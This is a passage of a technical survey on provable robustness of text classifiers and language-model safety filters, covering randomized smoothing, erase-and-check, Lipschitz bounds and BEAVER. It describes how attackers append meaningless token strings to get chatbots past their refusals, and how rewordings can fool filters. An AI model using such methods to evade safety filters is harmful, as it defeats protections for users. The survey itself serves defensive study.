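SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB also depended on its substitution lists. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called CISS and tested several methods with the lists of Jia and colleagues, allowing every word to change and leaving out the language-model filter. The table shows the certified accuracy from their tests.

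| Method | Classifier | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Convolutional network | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| IBP | BERT | No usable result | No usable result |
| SAFER | BERT | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | BERT behind a small encoder | 90.58% | 76.45% |

IBP failed on BERT because its intervals become too loose in such a deep network. SAFER worked on BERT, but its certified accuracy on IMDB was 18 points lower than with SAFER's own lists. That accuracy was about the same as a small convolutional network's on IMDB, and SAFER was three points worse on Yelp. The small network's guarantee was deterministic, so on these tests SAFER gave up certainty to reach a larger model and gained almost no certified accuracy.

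CISS combines the two approaches. A shallow convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector, and IBP computes a limit R̂ on how far any allowed swaps can move that vector. The program then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and passes the result through a decoder to BERT. If p is the lower confidence limit for the winning class, the vote is safe against any movement up to

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

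where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program issues a certificate if this distance is at least R̂.

IBP works here because it only has to pass through a few layers, while the smoothing vote covers BERT. But Zhao and colleagues have to train the encoder and the classifier together, so CISS is no longer a black-box method.

It also needs many samples. The program first draws 50 noisy vectors to find the winner, then 30,000 to certify it with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 1, the safe distance is about 3.5 if all 30,000 votes agree. It would be only about 2.5 with 1,000 unanimous votes, because a few votes in every thousand could still go the other way in a larger sample.

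### Certificates for ChatGPT

More recent work applies smoothing to large language models prompted to act as classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested their clustering method, CluCERT, on ChatGPT-3.5, which they could only query. They drew 1,000 altered copies of each text and used a confidence level of 95%. The table gives the average number of changed words that the certificates allow. SelfDenoise is the 2024 method in which a language model fills in the hidden words. GSM8K is a collection of mathematical word problems.

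| Method | Film reviews (SST) | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Looking up synonyms instead of generating them also made CluCERT about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise.

This shortcut undermines the proof. The masking argument requires that two texts give the same copy whenever the words that differ are hidden. That holds if the program fills the gaps using only the visible words, but it has to know the hidden word to look up a synonym in WordNet. If the attacker has replaced "good" with "terrible", the program fills the gap with a synonym of "terrible", and the copies no longer match.

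Another problem is that the clustering step discards copies outside the largest cluster, although the formula for Δ assumes that the program counts all of them. The program also estimates the counterpart of β from the winning probability, as *MaskPure* does.

Even a correct radius would apply only to a shortened version of the user's text. Before certification, a language model ranks the words by importance, and the program keeps only the top ones. A single change to the full text could alter which words the program keeps, and so cause several changes in the shortened text.

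On GSM8K, a certificate for one word also covers changing a number in the question. A model that gives the same answer whether a shirt costs five dollars or seven is not solving the problem. The average radius of 1.16 is therefore more plausibly a measure of stability under the program's own substitutions than a guarantee.

### When attacks break certificates

In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked texts that already had certificates. Their three models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The largest model, Phi-3.5-MoE, has 42 billion parameters and uses 6.6 billion at a time.

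They certified 100 texts per dataset at 90% confidence, using 100 copies of each text to find the winning label and 500 to estimate its probability. Three attack programs then searched for a text within the certified radius that changed the smoothed classifier's answer. The table shows the results for RanMASK on SST, with and without the new method. "Certified" means that the text's radius was at least one word.

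| Model | Certified, RanMASK | Of these, broken | Certified, with CertMoE | Of these, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |

A third or more of the certificates were false, far above the 10% that the confidence level allows. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the routers, which can choose different experts when a word changes. They argue that the certificate then applies to a different model. CertMoE first uses votes to identify a pool of experts from which the router should keep choosing, then certifies the model restricted to that pool. This roughly doubles the running time.

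Their explanation conflicts with the basic theorem of smoothing. A model that picks its experts according to the text is still a fixed function from texts to answers, which is all the theorem requires. The ReLUs in an ordinary network also switch on and off as the input changes.

The masking rate is a more likely cause. The experiments hid only 20% of the words, so a single changed word was visible in about 80% of the copies. As explained earlier, no worst-case certificate is possible at that rate. Wang, Gao and colleagues estimate β and a similar constant from samples, and their certificates must have depended on those estimates. Running the same test on a model without experts would show whether the routers matter.

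Another result suggests that the estimates are the problem. Attacks broke 6% of CertMoE's certificates for the Qwen model when the pool contained 20% of the experts, 45% when it contained 40%, and 48% when it contained 60%. Under the theorem, the confidence should be the same for every pool size, so the low figure depends on a good choice of setting, which the researchers made using separate validation data. CertMoE may be a useful filter for unreliable certificates, but these experiments do not show that it provides the claimed guarantee.

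### Which classifier has the guarantee?

Even a valid certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original model f. The votes on texts with 45 hidden words do not determine how f classifies the full text. An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy g and run a vote on every query.

Wang, Gao and colleagues describe CertMoE as a tool that runs only when someone requests a certificate, while the model otherwise works as usual. Users therefore get their answers from the original model, f, which has no certificate. The paper's final theorem equates f's answer with that of the smoothed, restricted model, but the proof does not justify this step.

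The guarantee also applies to an ideal vote over all possible copies. In the 50-word example, a winning probability of 0.80 is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.524 after three changes. If it falls to 0.524, a vote of 1,000 copies picks the wrong class about 6% of the time. The program can decline to answer when the vote is close, as CISS does, but an attacker can then make it decline.

Certification by sampling takes a lot of computation. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues use 1,000 copies of each review for a prediction and another 4,000 for a certificate, so certifying 1,000 reviews takes five million runs of their base classifier, RoBERTa (a transformer similar to BERT). IBP needs about as much computation as two runs per review. Deterministic methods can also certify robustness to changes within a given edit distance, although the one that Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues cite works only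 for convolutional networks.

### Better votes from fewer copies

Noise lowers accuracy less if the classifier has been trained on it. Ye and colleagues train their base classifier on randomly altered texts, but this is not possible for a model behind a web interface. Denoising leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a second model to fill in the hidden words before the copy is passed to the classifier. The certificate remains valid as long as the second model uses only the visible words, because the two models together count as one base classifier.

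On SST with Vicuna, an open chatbot, Wang and colleagues report 84.2% accuracy on unaltered text for RanMASK and 90.4% for SelfDenoise. The gain on AG News was smaller, from 82.3% to 84.1%. Denoising can improve the vote but doesn't change Δ. With five of 50 words visible, the limit is still six changes, however good the second model is.

Denoising doesn't always help, either. On AG News with 70% of the words hidden, *MaskPure* reports a median of two certified words both with and without denoising, and slightly lower accuracy with it (93.1% against 94.5%). The paper warns that this comparison is not entirely fair.

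Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues adjust the noise to the length of the text. Their deletion rate for a text of n words is 1 − k/n, with a minimum for short texts, so about k words remain on average. This method and a more finely tuned version raised the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with RanMASK and a fixed deletion rate, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most two points.

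A clear vote needs fewer samples. If the classifier gives all 500 copies the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is 0.994 at 95% confidence, which is enough to certify the 50-word example against six changed words. A program could stop early on easy texts and use large samples only for close votes.

A filter for dangerous inputs can also use a lower threshold for the "unsafe" class. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a safety filter that checks text and images together. The filter flags an input if the probability of an "unsafe" vote exceeds a threshold well below ½. With a threshold of 0.1, the 50-word example could tolerate up to 17 changed words instead of six if the classifier labels about 99% of the copies of the original text "unsafe". The lower threshold causes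 more false alarms, because the filter also blocks harmless inputs if more than a tenth of their copies are labeled "unsafe".

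## Can the classifier or the property be changed to make a firm guarantee affordable?

Randomized smoothing can be applied to large models because its guarantee is probabilistic rather than certain. If the perturbation set is small enough, a program can instead run the classifier on every text in it. This gives an exact answer for any model, including a commercial one behind a web interface, and a counterexample for every failure.

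### Running every variant

If each of n words has m substitutes and the attacker changes exactly k words, there are C(n, k) · mᵏ variants. The table uses eight substitutes per word and assumes the classifier handles 1,000 texts per second, which is probably optimistic for long reviews.

| Words changed | 20-word sentence | Time | 200-word review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.2 seconds | 1,600 | 1.6 seconds |
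| 2 | 12,160 | 12 seconds | 1.3 million | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 583,680 | 10 minutes | 672 million | 8 days |
| 4 | 19.8 million | 5.5 hours | 265 billion | 8 years |

For one or two swaps, testing every substitution is much faster than using the transformer verifiers. Liu and colleagues' optimiser needed an average of 974 seconds to bound small movements of a single word's embedding in a six-layer model. Testing eight substitutes for that word takes eight runs of the model, whatever its size. The verifier's proof also covers vectors that lie between the embeddings of actual words, but an attacker who has to type words cannot use those.

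Enumeration fails when every word can change, whereas IBP can still certify a small network in milliseconds.

Choosing test sentences more cleverly does not avoid this limit. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that has access only to a model's answers must in the worst case query every input in the set, because the model might fail on any sentence the verifier skips. To do better, a verifier has to use the model's inner workings, as the exact method for a single attention head does, or rely on known structure in the classifier.

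Even an exact check applies only to the program that ran. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a compiled digit classifier on the same inputs in batches of 256 and one at a time. Four of 25,088 decisions changed, because the compiled program rounds differently at different batch sizes.

### Erasing what an attacker may have added

Enumeration takes much less computation if the attacker can only add text. Many chatbots refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get past this by appending a string of apparently meaningless tokens. If the string has at most 20 tokens, there are too many possible strings to list, but only 20 possible lengths.

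*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a method called erase-and-check. The method runs a filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe, on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method flags the prompt.

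Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends six tokens. The version with those six tokens erased is P, so the program flags the attack too. The proof depends only on the filter's answer on P. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter flags, which can be measured without running any attacks.

Kumar and colleagues prompted the language model Llama 2 to act as the filter, and it flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection. They also trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, for the task, and it flagged all 120 of its test prompts. With so few prompts, its true detection rate could still be as low as 97.5% at 95% confidence.

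The method also covers tokens inserted elsewhere, but the number of filter calls grows quickly. The counts below are for a 40-token prompt that turns out to be safe.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 10,701 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | 4,598,479 |

Checking a safe prompt with DistilBERT on one GPU took 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. The prompts averaged only about 14 tokens.

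Every additional call is another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with an independent probability of 0.1%, the program would flag 2% of safe prompts after 21 calls and 46% after 611. DistilBERT did much better, labelling at least 98% of safe prompts correctly in all three settings, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts. Llama 2, which had no such training, labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly when the program erased up to 20 tokens from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when the program erased blocks.

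The safe prompts were easy, however. ChatGPT wrote them, and they cover subjects such as Marie Curie and solar energy. A harder case is "Write a guide to the dangers of committing fraud". Erasing three words leaves "Write a guide to committing fraud", which a good filter should flag, so the program rejects a harmless request. A better filter can't prevent this, because the guarantee covers every insertion, including those that make a harmful request harmless.

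Erase-and-check relies on the fact that attackers want harmful prompts to look safe and not the reverse, so it needs only one shortened version of a prompt to be flagged. Smoothing over the same versions would require a majority to be flagged, and Kumar and colleagues show that it could then cover at most ten appended tokens when the program erases up to 20.

They also tested a faster variant that checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. It detected more than 90% of the attacks they generated and took 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it provides no certificate.

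The certificate requires the harmful prompt to survive intact within the longer one, so it does not cover an attacker who rephrases the request. It also does not cover someone who runs an open model without the filter, an objection that Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raise to filters in general in *BEAVER*. They also list erase-and-check among methods with statistical guarantees. That description fits the Llama 2 version, whose answers vary randomly, but with DistilBERT the guarantee is deterministic for each prompt that the filter flags.

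### Limiting how much one edit can matter

One can build a classifier whose scores change only slowly as the text changes, instead of checking the variants. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) does this for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

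Let g(x) be the margin between the classifier's answer and another class. Suppose that a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, satisfies

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · (Levenshtein distance between x and x′)

for all texts x and x′. If the margin is 2.4 and G is 1, two edits can lower the margin to 0.4 at worst, so the answer stays the same. The certified radius is g(x)/G, rounded down, for the class where this is smallest. G depends only on the network's weights, so the program computes it once, and a certificate then takes a single run of the classifier.

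IBP cannot provide this guarantee. It needs inputs of fixed length, and an insertion changes the length. Even with replacements only, the edit could fall on any character, so every position needs a box around the whole alphabet, and together the boxes contain every text of that length. The earlier method of Huang and colleagues avoids this problem, but it must run the first layers once for every possible edit, sometimes tens of thousands of times.

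To compute G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Inside the network a text is a sequence of vectors, so they need a distance between sequences that may differ in length. The ERP distance pairs up the vectors of two sequences in order and may leave some unpaired. A pair costs the distance between its two vectors, an unpaired vector costs its own length, and the ERP distance is the cheapest total. The constant is then

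G = ‖w_y − w_c‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E).

M(E) is the most that one edit can change the sequence of embeddings. It equals the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer with filters of width q reads each vector at q positions and multiplies it by a different matrix each time. The layer can therefore multiply the size of a change by at most M(K), the sum of those matrices' norms. ReLUs never enlarge a change. The first factor measures how differently the two classes weight the final features.

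Scaling up a network's weights enlarges its margins but also increases G. The training described in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) keeps this scaling from enlarging the margins by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant. The certified radius then grows only if the network separates the classes better.

On AG News, the method reached 38.80% certified accuracy for one edit and 13.93% for two, and it was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. The guarantees are deterministic, unlike those from random deletion, but the percentages are low. AG News has four equally common topics, so a program that always answered "sports" would be correct and provably robust on 25% of the items for any number of edits.

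For comparison, RanMASK classified 96.2% of AG News items correctly with 40% of the words hidden. To verify robustness to a single edit, an operator could keep such a transformer and test every variant of the text. A 240-character news item over an alphabet of 70 symbols has about 33,000 variants within one edit, which take half a minute to check at 1,000 texts per second. Two edits give more than 500 million variants, so a constant computed in advance becomes valuable.

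The bound is probably loose because it assumes the most damaging edit at every layer, even if no single edit is the worst for all of them. Huang and colleagues found a much higher exact robust accuracy on AG News, 87.1%, but it covers only typos that replace a character with one on a neighbouring key.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues expect that their approach can be extended to more complex models, but Agarwal and colleagues are more sceptical about transformers. They argue that global Lipschitz limits become more pessimistic with every layer and force attention weights to be nearly equal, even though much of a transformer's ability comes from attending sharply to a few words. Insertions make this worse, because a new token can take most of the attention at every position, and the ERP distance sums the changes over all positions.

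### Replacing the classifier with a program

Another option is to verify something simpler than a neural network. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, work with C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn. Its programs count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, then compare the counts. A crude sentiment classifier would need three rules:

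P = number of words of praise so far
N = number of words of criticism so far
Positive = (N < P)

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is a stream of values. Each count becomes the previous count, plus 1 if the condition holds at the current position. Existing tools can then try to prove that a property holds at every step, for inputs of any length. For example, they can check whether two programs accept the same strings. In the sentiment example, swapping one word of praise for another changes neither count, so the answer stays the same however long the text is and however many of these words are swapped.

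The tools can't settle every query, because it is undecidable in general whether a C-RASP program accepts any string at all. On benchmarks from earlier papers on C-RASP, learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total.

A proof about such a program does not apply to a transformer trained on the same task. Jiang and colleagues learn the program directly from examples, by making random changes and mostly keeping those that help. They do not extract it from a trained transformer, because the known translations work only for idealised transformers. The program and the transformer are therefore separate classifiers that may agree on all the examples but disagree on other inputs.

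Agarwal and colleagues start from the transformer and turn it into a weighted automaton. An ordinary finite automaton reads a text word by word and moves between a fixed number of states. It is easy to verify over substitution lists, because the verifier only has to track which states are reachable after each word. For a 20-word sentence with six choices per word and an automaton with 1,000 states, this takes at most 120,000 steps, although the substitutions allow 3.7 × 10¹⁵ different sentences. A weighted automaton attaches a number to every move, multiplies the numbers along each path and adds up the results, so it can represent probabilities. It is harder to verify, because the verifier has to track the weights as well as the states.

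The conversion has two steps and covers only a transformer with a single attention layer. Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as a network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running average of the values. This step is exact if one corrects a printed formula that divides by the sum of the weights twice. But the calculation uses the last word's query from the start, so the network needs the last word before it can process the first.

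The second step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, each up to a maximum length. Each cell contains the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states reproduces it exactly. Otherwise, the method finds an approximation of lower rank.

With a two-letter alphabet and a maximum length of ten, the table has about 4.2 million cells. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸, so the method as described is infeasible for ordinary text.

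A proof about the automaton carries over to the transformer only if the two are close on every text in the perturbation set. If each class score differs by at most e on every text, and the automaton scores the same class highest by more than 2e each time, then the transformer's answer stays the same across the set. However, proving that the scores differ by at most e on every text is itself a verification problem.

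Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether two models define nearly the same probability distribution over texts. Passing such a test would not guarantee robustness, because two distributions can be almost identical overall and still disagree on every harmful rewording if those rewordings are rare.

An operator can avoid the transfer problem by deploying the program or automaton itself, so that the guarantee applies to the classifier in use. However, this simpler model may be less accurate. Verifying a small network on top of a frozen encoder is a compromise, but it leaves the encoder unverified.

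### Asking only that failures be rare

One can also weaken the property so that large models can satisfy it. The weaker property requires that a random rewording change the answer with a probability of at most, say, 1%, rather than that no rewording change it. Li and colleagues designed their method mainly to test whether compilers change a model's predictions, but they also applied it to three text classifiers.

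In these tests, the program replaces each word, with a fixed probability, by one of its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space. It draws these random variants one by one, counts how often the classifier's answer changes, and updates a confidence interval for the failure probability. It returns "yes" once the whole interval is at or below 1%, and "no" once the whole interval is above 1.5%. If neither happens before it reaches a limit, it returns no verdict. Each kind of wrong verdict has a probability of at most 1%.

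As with randomized smoothing, the number of runs does not depend on the size of the model. If the answer never changes, a single test after 459 variants would be enough for a "yes" at 99% confidence. The program needs somewhat more variants than that because it checks the results after every draw, which gives it more chances to be wrong. With these settings, the formula for the limit gives about 22,100 draws.

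Li and colleagues searched for the highest replacement rate at which each text still received a "yes". The table shows how many texts received a "yes" at some replacement rate above zero, for each of two compilers.

| Classifier and data | TorchInductor | TensorRT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (SST) | 82 of 100 | 42 of 81 |
| BERT, AG News | 55 of 64 | 29 of 69 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews (SST) | 71 of 94 | 70 of 92 |

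Li and colleagues included only texts on which an attack using the same substitutes had succeeded, so every text in the table has a known harmful rewording. None of them can therefore receive a deterministic certificate for the full set of substitutes, but most passed the weaker test because harmful rewordings can be rare.

A "yes" at a replacement rate above zero means little by itself. At a rate of 0.05%, a 20-word text stays unaltered 99% of the time, so any classifier would pass. The search also weakens the guarantee, because each rate tested adds a chance of error. For the image classifiers in the same paper, confidence in the final result fell from 99% to between 68% and 78%. Dividing the error allowance among the tests would restore it but require about 50% more samples.

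This property is useful against accidental changes if the random replacements resemble them, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who deliberately looks for the rare failures. Li and colleagues do not claim that their substitutions preserve meaning.

### Bounding what a language model will write

BEAVER provides deterministic guarantees for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than any verifier of text classifiers can handle. It reaches this scale by fixing the prompt and proving a guarantee about the probability that the model's response has a given property, such as containing no toxic language. The guarantee does not cover robustness over a set of reworded inputs.

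A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, a separate program called an oracle checks whether it has the property.

Suppose the completed responses that pass have a total probability of 0.62 and those that fail have 0.15. The remaining 0.23 belongs to unfinished responses, which could all pass or all fail, so the probability that a response passes lies between 0.62 and 0.85. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops. They require no analysis of attention or any other layer, because the program runs the model on a known input.

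Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of a good response is below 0.9. They tested five models on 300 prompts per task, with responses of at most 32 tokens. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on each of the toxicity and insecure-code tasks. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that samples whole responses, while running the model less than a quarter as often. On insecure code, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

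The proofs apply only to the model's unmodified probabilities, so they don't cover other common ways of choosing the next token. Longer responses also make the tree much larger. For toxicity, the oracle is itself a neural text classifier, Detoxify, and the proof assumes its labels are correct. If a harmless change of wording fools Detoxify, the bounds will still be correct for the probability that Detoxify labels a response toxic, but that is not the same as the probability that the response is toxic.

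Wadhwa and colleagues also use a random sample of prompts to estimate what share of a large collection is risky. The collection combines ordinary requests with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. For each of the five models, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task are risky, meaning that the model reveals a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. This conclusion about the collection is statistical, even though it rests on deterministic bounds for each sampled prompt.

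To prove robustness with BEAVER, an operator would have to verify every rewording of the prompt separately. At two minutes each, the 160 single-word swaps in a 20-word sentence would take more than five hours. If the language model classifies by outputting a single token, one run per rewording gives the exact probability of each answer, so the method reduces to enumerating the rewordings.
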